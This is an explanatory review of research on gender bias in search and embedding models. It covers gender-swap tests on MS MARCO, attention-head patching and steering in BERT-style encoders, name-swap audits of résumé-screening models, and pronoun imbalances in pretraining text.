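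## Does an encoder score a text differently when only its gender changes?

It often does, but which gender benefits depends on the model. In five small bi-encoders, male versions of a document tended to score higher than female ones. In larger models that employers could use to search résumés, changing the name changes the score a lot, with some models favoring men and others favoring women. Much of that change has little to do with gender, because replacing one woman's name on a résumé with another woman's can change its score about as much.

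### What a swap keeps constant

In a gender-swap test, the researcher changes only the gendered words in a text, such as "father" to "mother", and has the model score both versions for the same query. The subject, the quality of the answer and the rest of the collection stay the same, so any difference in score must come from how the model handles the changed words.

A difference in score after a gender swap may not be caused by gender. "Father" and "mother" also differ in spelling, in how often they occur in the training text and sometimes in their number of tokens. A model might score a profile of "Damaris" below one of "John" only because "Damaris" appears less often in its training text. To rule this out, a study also needs swaps that change the words but not the gender.

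### Swapping every gendered word in MS MARCO

In their swap of the MS MARCO collection, Abolghasemi and colleagues used grammatical information to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". They compared each ranker's results before and after the swap using rank-biased overlap (RBO). Unlike the simplified RBO used for job titles, the standard version gives more weight to the top of the list:

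$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}p^{\,j-1}\,\frac{|A_j\cap B_j|}{j}$$

$A_j$ and $B_j$ are the top $j$ results from the original and the swapped collection, and $p$ sets how quickly the weight falls with depth. With $p$ at 0.9, the value they chose, each depth counts 10% less than the one before it, and the first ten results determine about 86% of the score. If only the top two results change places, the overlap is 0 at depth 1 and complete at every other depth, so RBO is 0.9. If only the fifth and sixth results change places, RBO is 0.987.

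| Ranker | RBO, larger set of non-gendered queries | RBO, 215 fairness-sensitive queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| BERT | 0.974 | 0.951 |
| MiniLM | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| TinyBERT | 0.971 | 0.952 |

(The column labels in the published table appear to be reversed. The assignment here follows the balance scores printed beside each value, which match the paper's main results for the two query sets.)

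BM25's rankings changed least on both sets, although its lists were the least balanced. On the larger set, the four rankers' scores are almost equal. On the fairness-sensitive queries, BM25's score is equivalent to swapping the top two results for 27% of queries and changing nothing else. BERT's is equivalent to doing so for 49%. The cross-encoders therefore seem to respond to gendered words mainly on sensitive topics, but there are only 215 fairness-sensitive queries, and Abolghasemi and colleagues report no significance tests for the overlap scores. RBO also doesn't measure the direction of changes, so it can't show whether they helped passages about men or about women.

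BM25's rankings can change only if the query contains a word that the swap removed or inserted, most likely a first name with another use. For example, if the swap replaces "Charlotte" with a man's name throughout the collection, BM25 loses its best matches for a query about the weather in Charlotte, North Carolina. Because BM25 has no representation of gender, the change in its rankings shows roughly how much the swap alone disturbs rankings. On the larger query set, that disturbance accounts for nearly all of the change in the cross-encoders' rankings too.

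The swap also leaves words such as "nurse" and "babysitter" unchanged, and these may carry gender associations. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine models that turn biographies into vectors. Removing the explicit gender words did not remove all the gender information from the vectors, which suggests that the remaining words carry some of it. A model could therefore give the "he" and "she" versions of a text the same score and still treat a typical man's biography differently from a typical woman's.

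### Male, female and neutral versions of the same document

Chen and colleagues looked at scores instead of rankings. They ran five bi-encoders on *Grep-BiasIR*, the test set that pairs each query with male, female and neutral versions of the same document. Three of the models are versions of DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, and the other two are BERT and MiniLM, another small model.

All five models gave many documents nearly the same score in every version. Where the scores differed, they tended to score the gendered versions below the neutral one, and male versions above female ones. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* reports a similar result from a pilot test with BERT vectors, in which male versions often ranked higher for queries about careers and cognitive ability.

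When a neutral text is made gendered, the change in its score mostly does not depend on which gender it names. Chen and colleagues calculated how far each document's score moved when its neutral words became female and when they became male. The correlation between the two changes was 0.83 to 0.89, so they share about 69% to 79% of their variance. If a document's score falls a lot when "parent" becomes "mother", it usually also falls a lot when "parent" becomes "father". If both changes vary equally widely, the difference between the male and female versions' scores varies only about half as much as either change. One likely reason is that the neutral word often appears in the query, so either replacement removes a match.

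### Tracing the difference through the network

Chen and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that produce these differences. An encoder holds one vector for each token and updates it at every layer. Within a layer, several attention heads move information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. DistilBERT has six layers with 12 heads each, or 72 in total.

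Activation patching tests whether a particular vector matters. It needs two versions of a document that differ by one token, such as "women" and "men", and has three steps:

1. Run the lower-scoring version through the encoder and save all the intermediate vectors.
2. Do the same with the higher-scoring version.
3. Run the lower-scoring version again, but replace one of its vectors with the one saved from the other version, and measure how far the score rises.

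Repeating the third step for each layer and token produces a map of where the difference lies. If $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the two original scores and $s_{\text{patched}}$ is the score after the replacement, the effect is:

$$\text{PE}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1+(s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

Suppose the female version scores 30, the male version scores 31 and the replacement raises the female version's score to 30.6. The effect is then 0.6/√2, or 0.42. The 1 added under the root keeps pairs with tiny gaps from dominating the average. Chen and colleagues say an effect of 1 accounts for the whole difference, but a replacement that completely closes a gap of 1 has an effect of only 0.71. The effects are therefore useful for comparing parts of a network but are not percentages of the gap.

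Only the gendered word and the marker token at the start of the text had an effect. The gendered word already mattered before the first layer, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the difference originates in the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token. The difference has to start there by design, because the two versions of the text are identical except for that word.

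How much the gendered word matters in later layers depends on how the model turns its token vectors into one document vector. In the models that keep only the marker's vector, the word matters less in later layers and the marker matters more, because attention carries information from the word to the marker. In the others, which average all the token vectors, the word stays about equally important across layers because its own vector is included in the average.

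Chen and colleagues used path patching to find out which heads are involved. This method follows the effect of one component (the sender) through a later one (the receiver). They first ran both versions of the text and saved the vectors. In a third run, they used the lower-scoring version but replaced the sender's output with the one saved from the higher-scoring version, then saved the receiver's new output. In a fourth run, they used the lower-scoring version again and changed only the receiver, giving it the output saved from the third run. Any change in the score must then have come from the sender's effect on the receiver. They began at the last layer and worked backwards.

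In the DistilBERT models, five of the 72 heads stood out, and the two strongest were heads 3 and 11 of the last layer. The same few heads were involved in all three comparisons (male with female, male with neutral and female with neutral). Heads 3 and 11 also had the strongest effects in BERT's last layer. DistilBERT began training with copies of some of BERT's layers, which probably explains the match and makes it weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. In MiniLM, the least closely related model, the effect was weaker and spread over more heads.

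The analysis always compares a lower-scoring version of a text with a higher-scoring one, regardless of their genders. It shows how a change of gender leads to a change in score, but not why male versions tend to score higher.

### Why the same heads matter for relevance

As a check, Chen and colleagues switched the heads off one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average over all documents. The score differences shrank in all three comparisons, most between male and female versions, so the heads help cause them. But the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions did not shrink, and in those pairs the neutral word also appeared in the query. When the researchers removed these documents, the effect was more uniform.

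They conclude that the heads carry information about matching words as well as about gender. The experiment alone doesn't establish this. If the heads carried the matching information, switching them off should have reduced those gaps too, so at least part of that information must be carried elsewhere. Better evidence is that the heads gave more attention to words shared with the query in relevant documents than in non-relevant ones.

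A bi-encoder encodes the document separately from the query, so its heads can't match the document against the query's words. More likely, they collect the words that matter most to the document's subject, which a good query tends to use too. In an article about nursing for women, the same heads would then pass both "nursing" and "women" into the final vector, which is later compared with the query. Chen and colleagues describe the heads as general collection points, not as a separate circuit for gender, and note that earlier work found similar heads in a cross-encoder. Turning these heads down to reduce gender differences is therefore risky, because it might also remove information needed for the search.

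### Steering the scores

Chen and colleagues tried intervening anyway, at both ends of the route. They calculated the average difference between the vectors for male and female versions, multiplied it by a number between −5 and 5, and added the result to the model's vectors as it ran. This technique, called steering, needs no retraining. They tested it on 100 documents.

Adding a multiple of the difference to the gendered word's input embedding brought the male and female scores closer together, whether the multiplier was positive or negative. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the method neutralises gender or just adds noise. A third possibility is that a large enough addition in either direction hides the original difference, because BERT-type models rescale their vectors at every layer. In the invented two-number example from the first section, the "He" passage was (2, 0.5) and the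 "She" passage was (2, −0.5), which point 28 degrees apart. Their difference is (0, 1). Adding five times that difference to both gives (2, 5.5) and (2, 4.5), which are only 4 degrees apart, and subtracting it has the same effect.

Steering the last layer's heads with a multiplier of 5 favored the female versions, while −5 favored the male ones. An engineer could in principle use this to correct a model that favors one gender. But the heads also carry information about the text's subject, and nobody has measured how steering affects search quality. The researchers also built and tested the steering vectors on the same small dataset, so the method may work less well on ordinary web pages.

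The findings about attention heads are also limited to small models of BERT's generation and one set of 118 English queries. Chen and colleagues focused on attention because it had the largest effects, but their early results suggest that the MLPs also play a part.

### Names on résumés

Most of the evidence on larger models comes from hiring, where the job description is the query and the résumés are the documents. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three bi-encoders built on Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. These were the best open retrieval models of their size at the time.

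Wilson and Caliskan collected 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, and the first name came from one of four lists of 20 names, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Every résumé appeared with every name, so the groups were equally qualified. For each job description, they took the 10% of résumés with the most similar vectors and used a chi-square test to check whether one group was overrepresented. With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each comparison. The table gives their percentages as numbers of tests.

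| Names compared | Men significantly favored | Women significantly favored | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| All, with résumés cut to a name and job title | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| White names only | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Black names only | 4 | 18 | 5 |

The first row is Wilson and Caliskan's main result for gender. All three tests that favored women came from one model, GritLM, and concerned engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers. Average similarity was significantly higher for men among accountants and miscellaneous managers. These differences don't match women's actual share of each job, since women make up only 15% of engineers but 57% of accountants in the American statistics that the paper cites. Wilson and Caliskan infer that the models treat men as the default instead of applying stereotypes about particular jobs.

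However, the rows of the table are difficult to reconcile. Women did better than men among White names and much better among Black names, yet men did better when the two were combined. The cut-off could explain this, because the top 10% of the combined pool is not the same as the top 10% of each half. But it can't explain the average similarities for miscellaneous managers, which are also higher for women in both groups and higher for men overall. Within a single model, the average over two equal halves would have to be higher for women too. The figures may come from different models, or one of the analyses may have its male and female labels reversed. Wilson and Caliskan don't discuss the conflict, so their result is weak evidence that these models favor men.

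A count of significant tests also doesn't measure how large the differences were, since even a trivial difference is detectable with enough résumés. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, for example, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tested each job posting separately, and an average of 3.7% of the tests found that the selected résumés were unevenly spread over the four groups. When they pooled the same résumés by occupation, the share rose to 30.7%. They attribute most of the increase to the sensitivity of the measure. Reports of hiring tests rarely give readers a way to judge such numbers. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) counted 28 sets of fairness results from research on hiring tools, and 21 had no confidence interval or other measure of variability.

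### Different models favor different genders

Seshadri and colleagues tested four commercial models (two from OpenAI, one from Cohere and one from Mistral). They used 525 synthetic résumés, 1,175 real ones from a public dataset and 154 job postings, with 100 first names for each of the same four groups. Their main measure, exclusion, is the share of résumés in the top $n$ for a job that drop out when the names are changed.

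Different models favored different groups. With Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, White women were the largest group among the top 10% of résumés for 48% of the jobs tested, and Black men for 4%. With mistral-embed, White men were the largest group for 73% of the jobs, and White women for 5%.

Changing names in each direction produced the same pattern. With mistral-embed, 63% of the synthetic résumés in the top five dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, but only 28% did when a woman's name became a man's. With the other three models, résumés were more likely to drop out when a woman's name became a man's.

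Language models that generate text also differ in gender bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen of them on pairs of résumés and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favored men, by 1.9 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favored women by 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. These models don't rank by comparing vectors, so the result doesn't carry over to search, but it is another reason not to assume that a newer model favors men.

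### How much of the reaction is about gender

When Seshadri and colleagues changed the gender of the name, an average of 32% of the top synthetic résumés dropped out across the four models and several cut-offs. About the same share dropped out when they replaced a name with another from the same group, such as one White woman's name with another's, so the 32% is not in itself evidence of severe discrimination. Changing the layout by replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of résumés out of mistral-embed's top five, more than changing men's names to women's did.

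This is partly because of how the measure selects résumés. A résumé in the top five for a job often outranks near-identical ones by a tiny margin, partly because its exact wording happens to score well. Almost any change tends to remove that advantage, so the total share that drops out reflects how fragile the ranking is. The difference between the two directions is better evidence of gender bias, because both involve the same kind of change. Mistral-embed's gap of 35 percentage points is hard to explain by fragility alone.

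Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, examined how a new name changes the score itself. Kong used ColBERTv2, a retriever that keeps a vector for every token of the document instead of a single one. For each token of the query, it finds the most similar token in the document, and it adds up these similarities:

$$S(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\, q_i\cdot d_j$$

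Here $q_i$ and $d_j$ are the vectors of the query's and the document's tokens. Because the score is a sum, Kong could split any difference between two documents into one part for each query token. In one example, the query was "Who is an experienced doctor?" and the documents were profiles that differed only in the name, "Neha" or "Jasmine". Jasmine's profile scored 2.72 and Neha's 2.47, a difference of almost 10%, although both are women's names. The part for "doctor" was slightly higher for Neha, so the gap came from other tokens and doesn't look like a simple association between one of the names and medicine. Kong warns that these parts don't identify the cause, because every token's vector also reflects its context.

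Changing the name moved the score by an average of 11%, replacing it with an invented string of letters moved it by 14%, and changing a number in the text moved it by 1.5%. The exact figures are uncertain because each kind of change involved only five pairs of words and Kong didn't use ColBERT's official input format. Still, the size of the score change from a different name can't prove bias on its own if a meaningless string changes the score just as much.

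Kong's main experiment used 60 names with gender and race labels. For the query's grammatical words, such as "who" and "is", a name's gender predicted about 14% of the differences between names, and its spelling predicted about 13%. The two are hard to separate because men's and women's names tend to be spelled differently.

A large number of tests doesn't solve this problem if the same names keep recurring. Kong made 55,440 swaps but points out that they are not independent samples. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compared men's and women's biographies, producing up to 290 million pairs from a few thousand people. Treating every pair as independent made a difference in similarity of only 0.0046 appear overwhelmingly significant.

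The same concern applies to Wilson and Caliskan, who used the same 40 men's and 40 women's names on every résumé. If a model happens to score a few of the men's names highly, men will come out ahead in many occupations. A stricter test would treat each name as one observation. With 40 names per gender, the standard error of the gap is √(2/40), or 0.22, times the standard deviation among names of the same gender. The gap would have to be at least 0.45 standard deviations to reach twice its standard error, however many résumés the researchers used.

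### Languages with grammatical gender

Pronouns, job titles and grammatical endings can signal gender in a profile, as names can. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) left names out and changed only these other signals. They used a language model to write 4,019 freelancer profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch, and made gender-swapped versions of 669 of them. Recent models then ranked the profiles for 200 project descriptions and 200 short queries.

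Jouanneau and colleagues found disparities between the twins in languages with grammatical gender, where a swap changes more of the text. An English profile that begins "I am an experienced developer" stays the same for a man and a woman, but in French "développeur expérimenté" becomes "développeuse expérimentée". Nearly all the other tests described here used only English, so their results may understate the problem in other languages. Larger models were not consistently more or less sensitive to gender, and models of similar size could differ markedly. Jouanneau and colleagues also found that good retrieval and low sensitivity to gender don't necessarily conflict, so an employer may be able to choose a model that does well on both.

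## Does the skew come from the corpus, the training labels or the pretrained encoder?

The skew probably comes from all three, although researchers have only partly separated their effects. The corpus limits what a ranker can return, but on the 215 fairness-sensitive queries it accounts for only a quarter to a third of the one-sided results. Pretrained word vectors slightly increased the male lean of four older neural models, but Rekabsaz and Schedl did not run the same test on BERT. Changing the training examples affects the balance of results much more than changing the encoder. However, there is little evidence that the people who label those examples prefer passages about men.

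### What the collection can account for

A skewed collection produces skewed results even when the ranker has no gender preference. Suppose a collection has 1,000 equally good passages about nurses, 900 with "she" and 100 with "he". A ranker that ignores gender will return, on average, nine female passages and one male passage in a list of ten. The collection has enough male passages for an even list, but the ranker would have to favor them to produce one. Only a departure from the split expected from the collection is due to the ranker.

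Rekabsaz and colleagues estimated this expectation for the 215 queries by calculating the NFaiRR score of a randomly ordered list. The table shows their scores converted into one-sided results per list of ten.

| Ten results for the 215 queries | NFaiRR | One-sided results |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages from all of MS MARCO | 0.971 | 0.3 |
| Random passages from BM25's top 200 | 0.948 | 0.5 |
| Top ten of the four-layer BERT | 0.854 | 1.5 |
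| Top ten of BM25 | 0.786 | 2.1 |

MS MARCO as a whole accounts for 0.3 of BM25's 2.1 one-sided results. Passages on the subjects of these queries are slightly more gendered than the rest, which accounts for another 0.2. The other 1.6 appear when BM25 narrows the top 200 passages to ten, though much of that could come from how researchers selected the queries. On the 30 TREC queries, which nobody selected for skew, the top 200 passages account for nearly all of the one-sided results.

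NFaiRR doesn't measure the direction of bias, so these figures can't show whether the collection leans male. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that their signed measures don't correct for an uneven collection. The collection could explain all of the lean that their rankers share, but because all seven rankers searched the same passages, it can't by itself explain why BERT leaned further toward men than BM25 did.

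In a pilot study, Rekabsaz and colleagues removed gender-related words from queries and passages and found the results no more balanced. They give no figures, but the finding fits the earlier explanation that passages about actual people often rank highly because of their subject rather than their pronouns.

### More men than women in the pretraining text

An encoder's pretraining text is separate from the collection it later searches, and that text usually mentions men more often than women. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted the sentences with male and female pronouns in BERT's two sources, BooksCorpus and Wikipedia. *MISGENDERED* (2023) gives counts of "he" and "she" for C4, the Pile and OpenWebText, three large datasets for training language models.

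| Text | Male | Female | Male per female |
|---|---|---|---|
| BooksCorpus | 18.7 million | 13.5 million | 1.4 |
| Wikipedia | 16.3 million | 4.8 million | 3.4 |
| C4 | 552.7 million | 348.0 million | 1.6 |
| The Pile | 161.9 million | 68.0 million | 2.4 |
| OpenWebText | 15.8 million | 5.5 million | 2.9 |

BERT's two pretraining sources, Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, together have 1.9 sentences with a male pronoun for every one with a female pronoun. About three quarters of the sentences with a female pronoun come from BooksCorpus, although Wikipedia has three times as many words. Tan and Celis suggest that fiction represents the genders more equally than online text does.

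Other counts mostly agree. *ROBBIE* (2023) found more "he" than "she" in most of the public datasets it examined, with 3.78 times as many in Hacker News, a technology forum. It also cites the developers of PaLM, a Google language model, who found male pronouns in 30% of their training documents and female ones in 14%. One exception is *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023), which counted terms from its own list in a sample of English web pages. Feminine terms made up 0.120% of the words and masculine ones 0.115%. The sample had 2.5 million words, so the difference is about 130 out of 5,900 gendered terms, small enough to be chance. The size of the imbalance therefore depends on the text and on which words are counted, and pronouns seem to be more skewed toward men than some other terms.

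Text can create job stereotypes because the imbalance between "he" and "she" varies from job to job. If "he" were twice as common as "she" next to every word, no job would look more male than any other. In Wikipedia, 3.3% of sentences with a male pronoun mention a stereotypically male job, against 1.9% of those with a female pronoun. Stereotypically female jobs appear in 3.4% of each group. The ratio of male jobs to female jobs is therefore 1.7 times as high in sentences with male pronouns as in those with female pronouns. In BooksCorpus, it is 1.9 times as high.

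Scarcity can also have an effect of its own. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) reports that 66% of the different words in the Pile occur near "he", 44% near "she" and 42% near both, so about 24% occur near "he" but never near "she", and only 2% occur near "she" but never near "he". Some of this difference is noise, because "he" is also a Spanish verb form and the Pile contains some Spanish. Still, a model trained on the Pile will learn many of the rarer words only from text about men.

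### How to detect an association in word vectors

The gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2016 gives each word a score of its own. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues introduced a test for whole groups of words, modelled on psychologists' tests of implicit associations in people. Let $A$ be a set of male words, $B$ a set of female words, $X$ a set of stereotypically male jobs and $Y$ a set of stereotypically female ones. Each job $w$ gets a score for how much closer its vector is to the male words:

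$$s(w)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two groups of jobs, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

Suppose "engineer" scores 0.10, "carpenter" 0.06, "librarian" −0.04 and "nurse" −0.08. The group averages are 0.08 and −0.06, the standard deviation is 0.073, and $d$ is 0.14/0.073, or 1.9. To test for significance, the researcher redistributes the jobs between the two groups and counts how often a different split gives a larger difference.

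Fixed word vectors show strong associations on this test, but BERT's results are mixed. Tan and Celis ran 22 gender tests on a model with fixed vectors, and 16 showed a significant stereotype. Of 34 tests on each BERT model, 11 were significant for BERT-Base and 4 for BERT-Large.

BERT's results also depend on which vector researchers measure. When Tan and Celis paired men's and women's names with jobs, BERT-Base had an effect size of 0.98 in the word vectors but 0.30 in the marker's vector. When they paired the names with words for career and family, the effect was 0.67 in the word vectors and −0.74 in the marker's, which is the opposite of the stereotype. A cross-encoder calculates its score from the marker's vector, and training for search changes that vector further. An association in BERT's word vectors is therefore weak evidence about how a BERT ranker will behave.

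### Random vectors and pretrained vectors

A more direct way to test the effect of pretraining is to build the same ranker with and without it. Rekabsaz and Schedl did this with the four older neural models in their 2020 study, training each on MS MARCO twice, once starting from random word vectors and once from GloVe, a published set of fixed word vectors learned from a large body of text. Random vectors contain no gender associations, so any in the first version must come from MS MARCO. Word vectors make up almost all of these models' parameters. In KNRM, they account for all but 11 of the 109,481,411 parameters.

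The GloVe version of the model leaned at least as far toward men as the random version in 53 of 64 comparisons, which covered four models, four versions of the measure and four cut-offs. These comparisons overlap, as do those between BM25 and the neural models, so they are weaker evidence than 64 independent comparisons would be.

The effects were also small. For the Boolean RaB of the top ten, GloVe changed the lean by between 0.002 and 0.007, which is at most one extra male-only result in every 14 lists. The standard error of each difference is about 0.008 under the same assumptions as for BERT, so none of the four changes can individually be distinguished from chance.

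A male lean also does not require pretraining. When MatchPyramid started from random vectors, its lean was 0.040, almost the same as BM25's 0.039. PACRR had a larger male lean than BM25 whichever vectors it started from.

GloVe also improved the search results, raising MRR from 0.243 to 0.268 for ConvKNRM, from 0.228 to 0.242 for PACRR and from 0.230 to 0.240 for MatchPyramid. A more accurate ranker returns different passages, and if the best answers to these queries are more often about men, its results will skew further toward men even if its vectors carry no stereotypes. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of gender associations in the vectors.

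There was no version of BERT that started from random weights. Such a model would have to learn English from the search labels and would probably rank badly, so its results would be hard to interpret. A better control would be to pretrain two BERT models on the same text, with the genders balanced in one copy, and then train both on the same search labels. Any difference in skew would then come from the gender content of the pretraining text.

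### Different encoders with the same training examples

Another approach is to keep the training examples the same and change the encoder. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues trained cross-encoders from three pretrained models, BERT, DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA. Switching between them made almost no difference to the bias scores on the 1,765 non-gendered queries. NFaiRR was 0.776, 0.781 and 0.781, and Boolean ARaB was 0.096, 0.091 and 0.096.

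The researchers then kept the same encoders and changed the training examples. A cross-encoder learns from passages that answer a query and from negatives, passages assumed not to answer it. They had been drawing 20 negatives per query at random from BM25's results. When they replaced 12 of the 20 with the most gendered passages available, NFaiRR rose by 0.09 to 0.10, to between 0.867 and 0.881. That gain is about 20 times the largest difference between the encoders. The male lean changed much less, with Boolean ARaB falling by only about a tenth.

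Training examples therefore strongly influence how many gendered passages a ranker returns. But this doesn't show that ordinary training examples cause the skew, because teaching a ranker to avoid gendered passages would also reduce a skew that came from the collection or from pretraining. The same applies to *De-Biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking*, in which Bigdeli and colleagues reduced the bias of neural rankers by training them on matched pairs of queries about men and women. The similar scores of the three encoders don't rule out pretraining either, because all three may have learned much the same associations from similar text.

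Rankers built on the same encoder can differ in bias. The BERT-Base ranker from 2020 had a Boolean ARaB of 0.057 on these queries, and the one trained here had 0.096. This difference comes from either the training or some detail of the measurement, and it is larger than the differences between the three encoders.

### The passages that editors marked as answers

A ranker could learn to favor men from MS MARCO's labels in two ways. The marked passages could be about men more often without any bias in the editors' judgement, or the editors could have been biased, marking a passage about a man where they would have passed over the same passage about a woman.

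The training data is more gendered than the collection. When Rekabsaz and colleagues combined each training query with its passage, about 21% of the pairs had an imbalance of male and female words. For all the pairs to average 0.971, the neutrality score of a random passage, the imbalanced ones would have to average 0.86. They would then need nearly equal numbers of male and female words, which is implausible in short passages. The training data is probably more gendered because many people search for information about a particular man or woman.

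In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021) used a BERT classifier to sort 51,827 MS MARCO queries into 2,222 about men, 1,405 about women and 48,200 neutral ones. They then took 1,405 queries of each kind and analysed the passages marked relevant to them with the word-counting program LIWC.

Passages for female queries had more words for anxiety and sadness, and passages for male queries had more for anger, achievement and power. Passages for male queries also scored higher on personal concerns, a group of categories that includes work, leisure and money. Bigdeli and colleagues compare these differences with psychological research on men and women, and conclude that most of the differences reflect stereotypes.

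The topics of the queries are a simpler explanation for many of the differences. Female queries in the MS MARCO data include "what is mammogram screening?" and "effects of being pregnant", and male ones include questions about an athlete's championship rings and a celebrity's net worth. A good answer about breast cancer screening will contain words for anxiety, whoever marks it as relevant. This study doesn't compare the passage the editors marked with the others they saw for the same query, so it can't show a bias in their choices.

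Its most relevant finding here is that the passages marked as relevant to gender-neutral queries did not lean toward either gender. The result appears in a chart without exact figures, which could hide a lean as small as the differences between neural rankers and BM25. Still, the result does not support the idea that a ranker learns a strong male lean from the answers to neutral queries.

### Do people rate male and female versions alike?

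Researchers can run a gender-swap test on people as well as on models. *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) took six queries from *Grep-BiasIR* and showed workers on Mechanical Turk the male or female version of a document. The workers rated the document's relevance to the query from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Each average in the table comes from 50 workers.

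| Query | Relevant, female | Relevant, male | Non-relevant, female | Non-relevant, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what is considered plus size | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| how to become ceo | 1.62 | 1.74 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| when do babies start eating whole food | 1.74 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| what is the IQ of a gifted person | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| how to easily clean at home | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
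| how to build muscles | 1.38 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Average | 1.58 | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Krieg and colleagues expected workers to prefer the version that fits the stereotype. Among the relevant documents, five of the six differences were in that direction, but none was statistically significant. The largest was for cleaning at home (p = 0.053), where the female version said "housewife" and the male version "houseman". "Houseman" is so unusual that it may have put workers off for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

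The only significant difference went against the stereotype. For the query about plus sizes, workers gave a higher rating to the male version of a non-relevant document about being underweight (p = 0.048). The researchers suggest that the wording made it seem more surprising, and so more interesting, that men struggle with being underweight. With 12 tests, there is a 46% chance of at least one significant result even if gender makes no difference. Krieg and colleagues write in their introduction that female stereotypes "seem to be significantly influential", but the results don't support this.

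The table also shows a pattern that Krieg and colleagues don't discuss, because they were looking for stereotypes. The relevant documents have almost identical average ratings in their male and female versions, but raters scored all six non-relevant documents higher in the male version, by an average of 0.22 points. Six differences in the same direction would happen by chance about 3% of the time. This is only a hint, since it rests on six documents and comes from looking through the results afterwards. If it is real, raters are slightly more generous to non-relevant documents about men, and a ranker trained on their labels would learn the same preference.

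The experiment is weaker evidence about MS MARCO's own labels, because MS MARCO's editors chose among about ten passages while writing an answer, whereas these workers rated one document at a time. Krieg and colleagues also compared 10 women with 10 men on two of the queries and found no sign that the rater's gender mattered, but groups that small could reveal only a very large effect.

### Better results for queries about men

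Labels can also affect how well a search engine answers queries that do name a gender. *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,405 queries about men with 1,405 about women. The table gives the MRR for the top ten results.

| Ranker | Queries about men | Queries about women | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.278 | 0.228 | 22% |
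| BERT-Tiny | 0.407 | 0.340 | 20% |
| MiniLM | 0.491 | 0.429 | 14% |

Every ranker did better on queries about men. BM25 had the largest relative gap, although it has no pretrained encoder and is not trained on labels. Such a gap can therefore arise from the queries, the passages and the choice of which passages to mark as relevant. The neural rankers had smaller relative gaps but slightly larger absolute ones, between 0.062 and 0.067 compared with 0.050 for BM25.

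Seyedsalehi and colleagues attribute the gap between queries about men and women to word overlap. They measured overlap with BM25's formula and found that queries about men tend to overlap more with the passages marked as relevant to them than queries about women do. They argue that a neural ranker learns these high-overlap matches more readily. To test this, they grouped the training queries by overlap and matched each male query with a female query from the same group. Rankers trained on the matched queries had a significantly smaller gap. Filling the groups with computer-generated queries, instead of discarding unmatched ones, reduced the gap further.

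The example queries suggest why the overlap differs. "How old is tom selleck?" contains a rare name that any correct answer will repeat, so BM25 can easily find the answer. "Effects of being pregnant" uses common words that appear in thousands of passages. If queries about men are more often about celebrities and queries about women more often about health, the gap is partly due to the type of question. A fairer comparison would pair "how old is tom selleck?" with a question about an actress's age.

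MS MARCO's sparse labels could also exaggerate the gap, because many passages describe the effects of pregnancy well but editors usually marked only one. People who search for health information about women may therefore be getting better answers than the MRR suggests. To check this, researchers would need people to judge all the top results for both kinds of query.

Seyedsalehi, Salamat and colleagues (2025) later found a similar gap. In *Gender disentangled representation learning in neural rankers*, they report an MRR of 0.394 for male queries and 0.318 for female ones. They call this a 19% difference because they divide by the male score. Dividing by the female score, as in the table, gives 24%.

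They also sampled 10,000 gendered MS MARCO queries and found that more than 22% of the female queries returned mostly male documents, while about 16% of the male queries returned mostly female documents. They take this as evidence that trained rankers prefer documents about men. But the same difference would appear without any such preference if the collection had more text about men, or if its pages about women often mentioned husbands, fathers or sons. Errors in classifying the queries by gender could add to the difference if the classification was less reliable for women, as it was with the 2021 classifier.

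### Training data from language models

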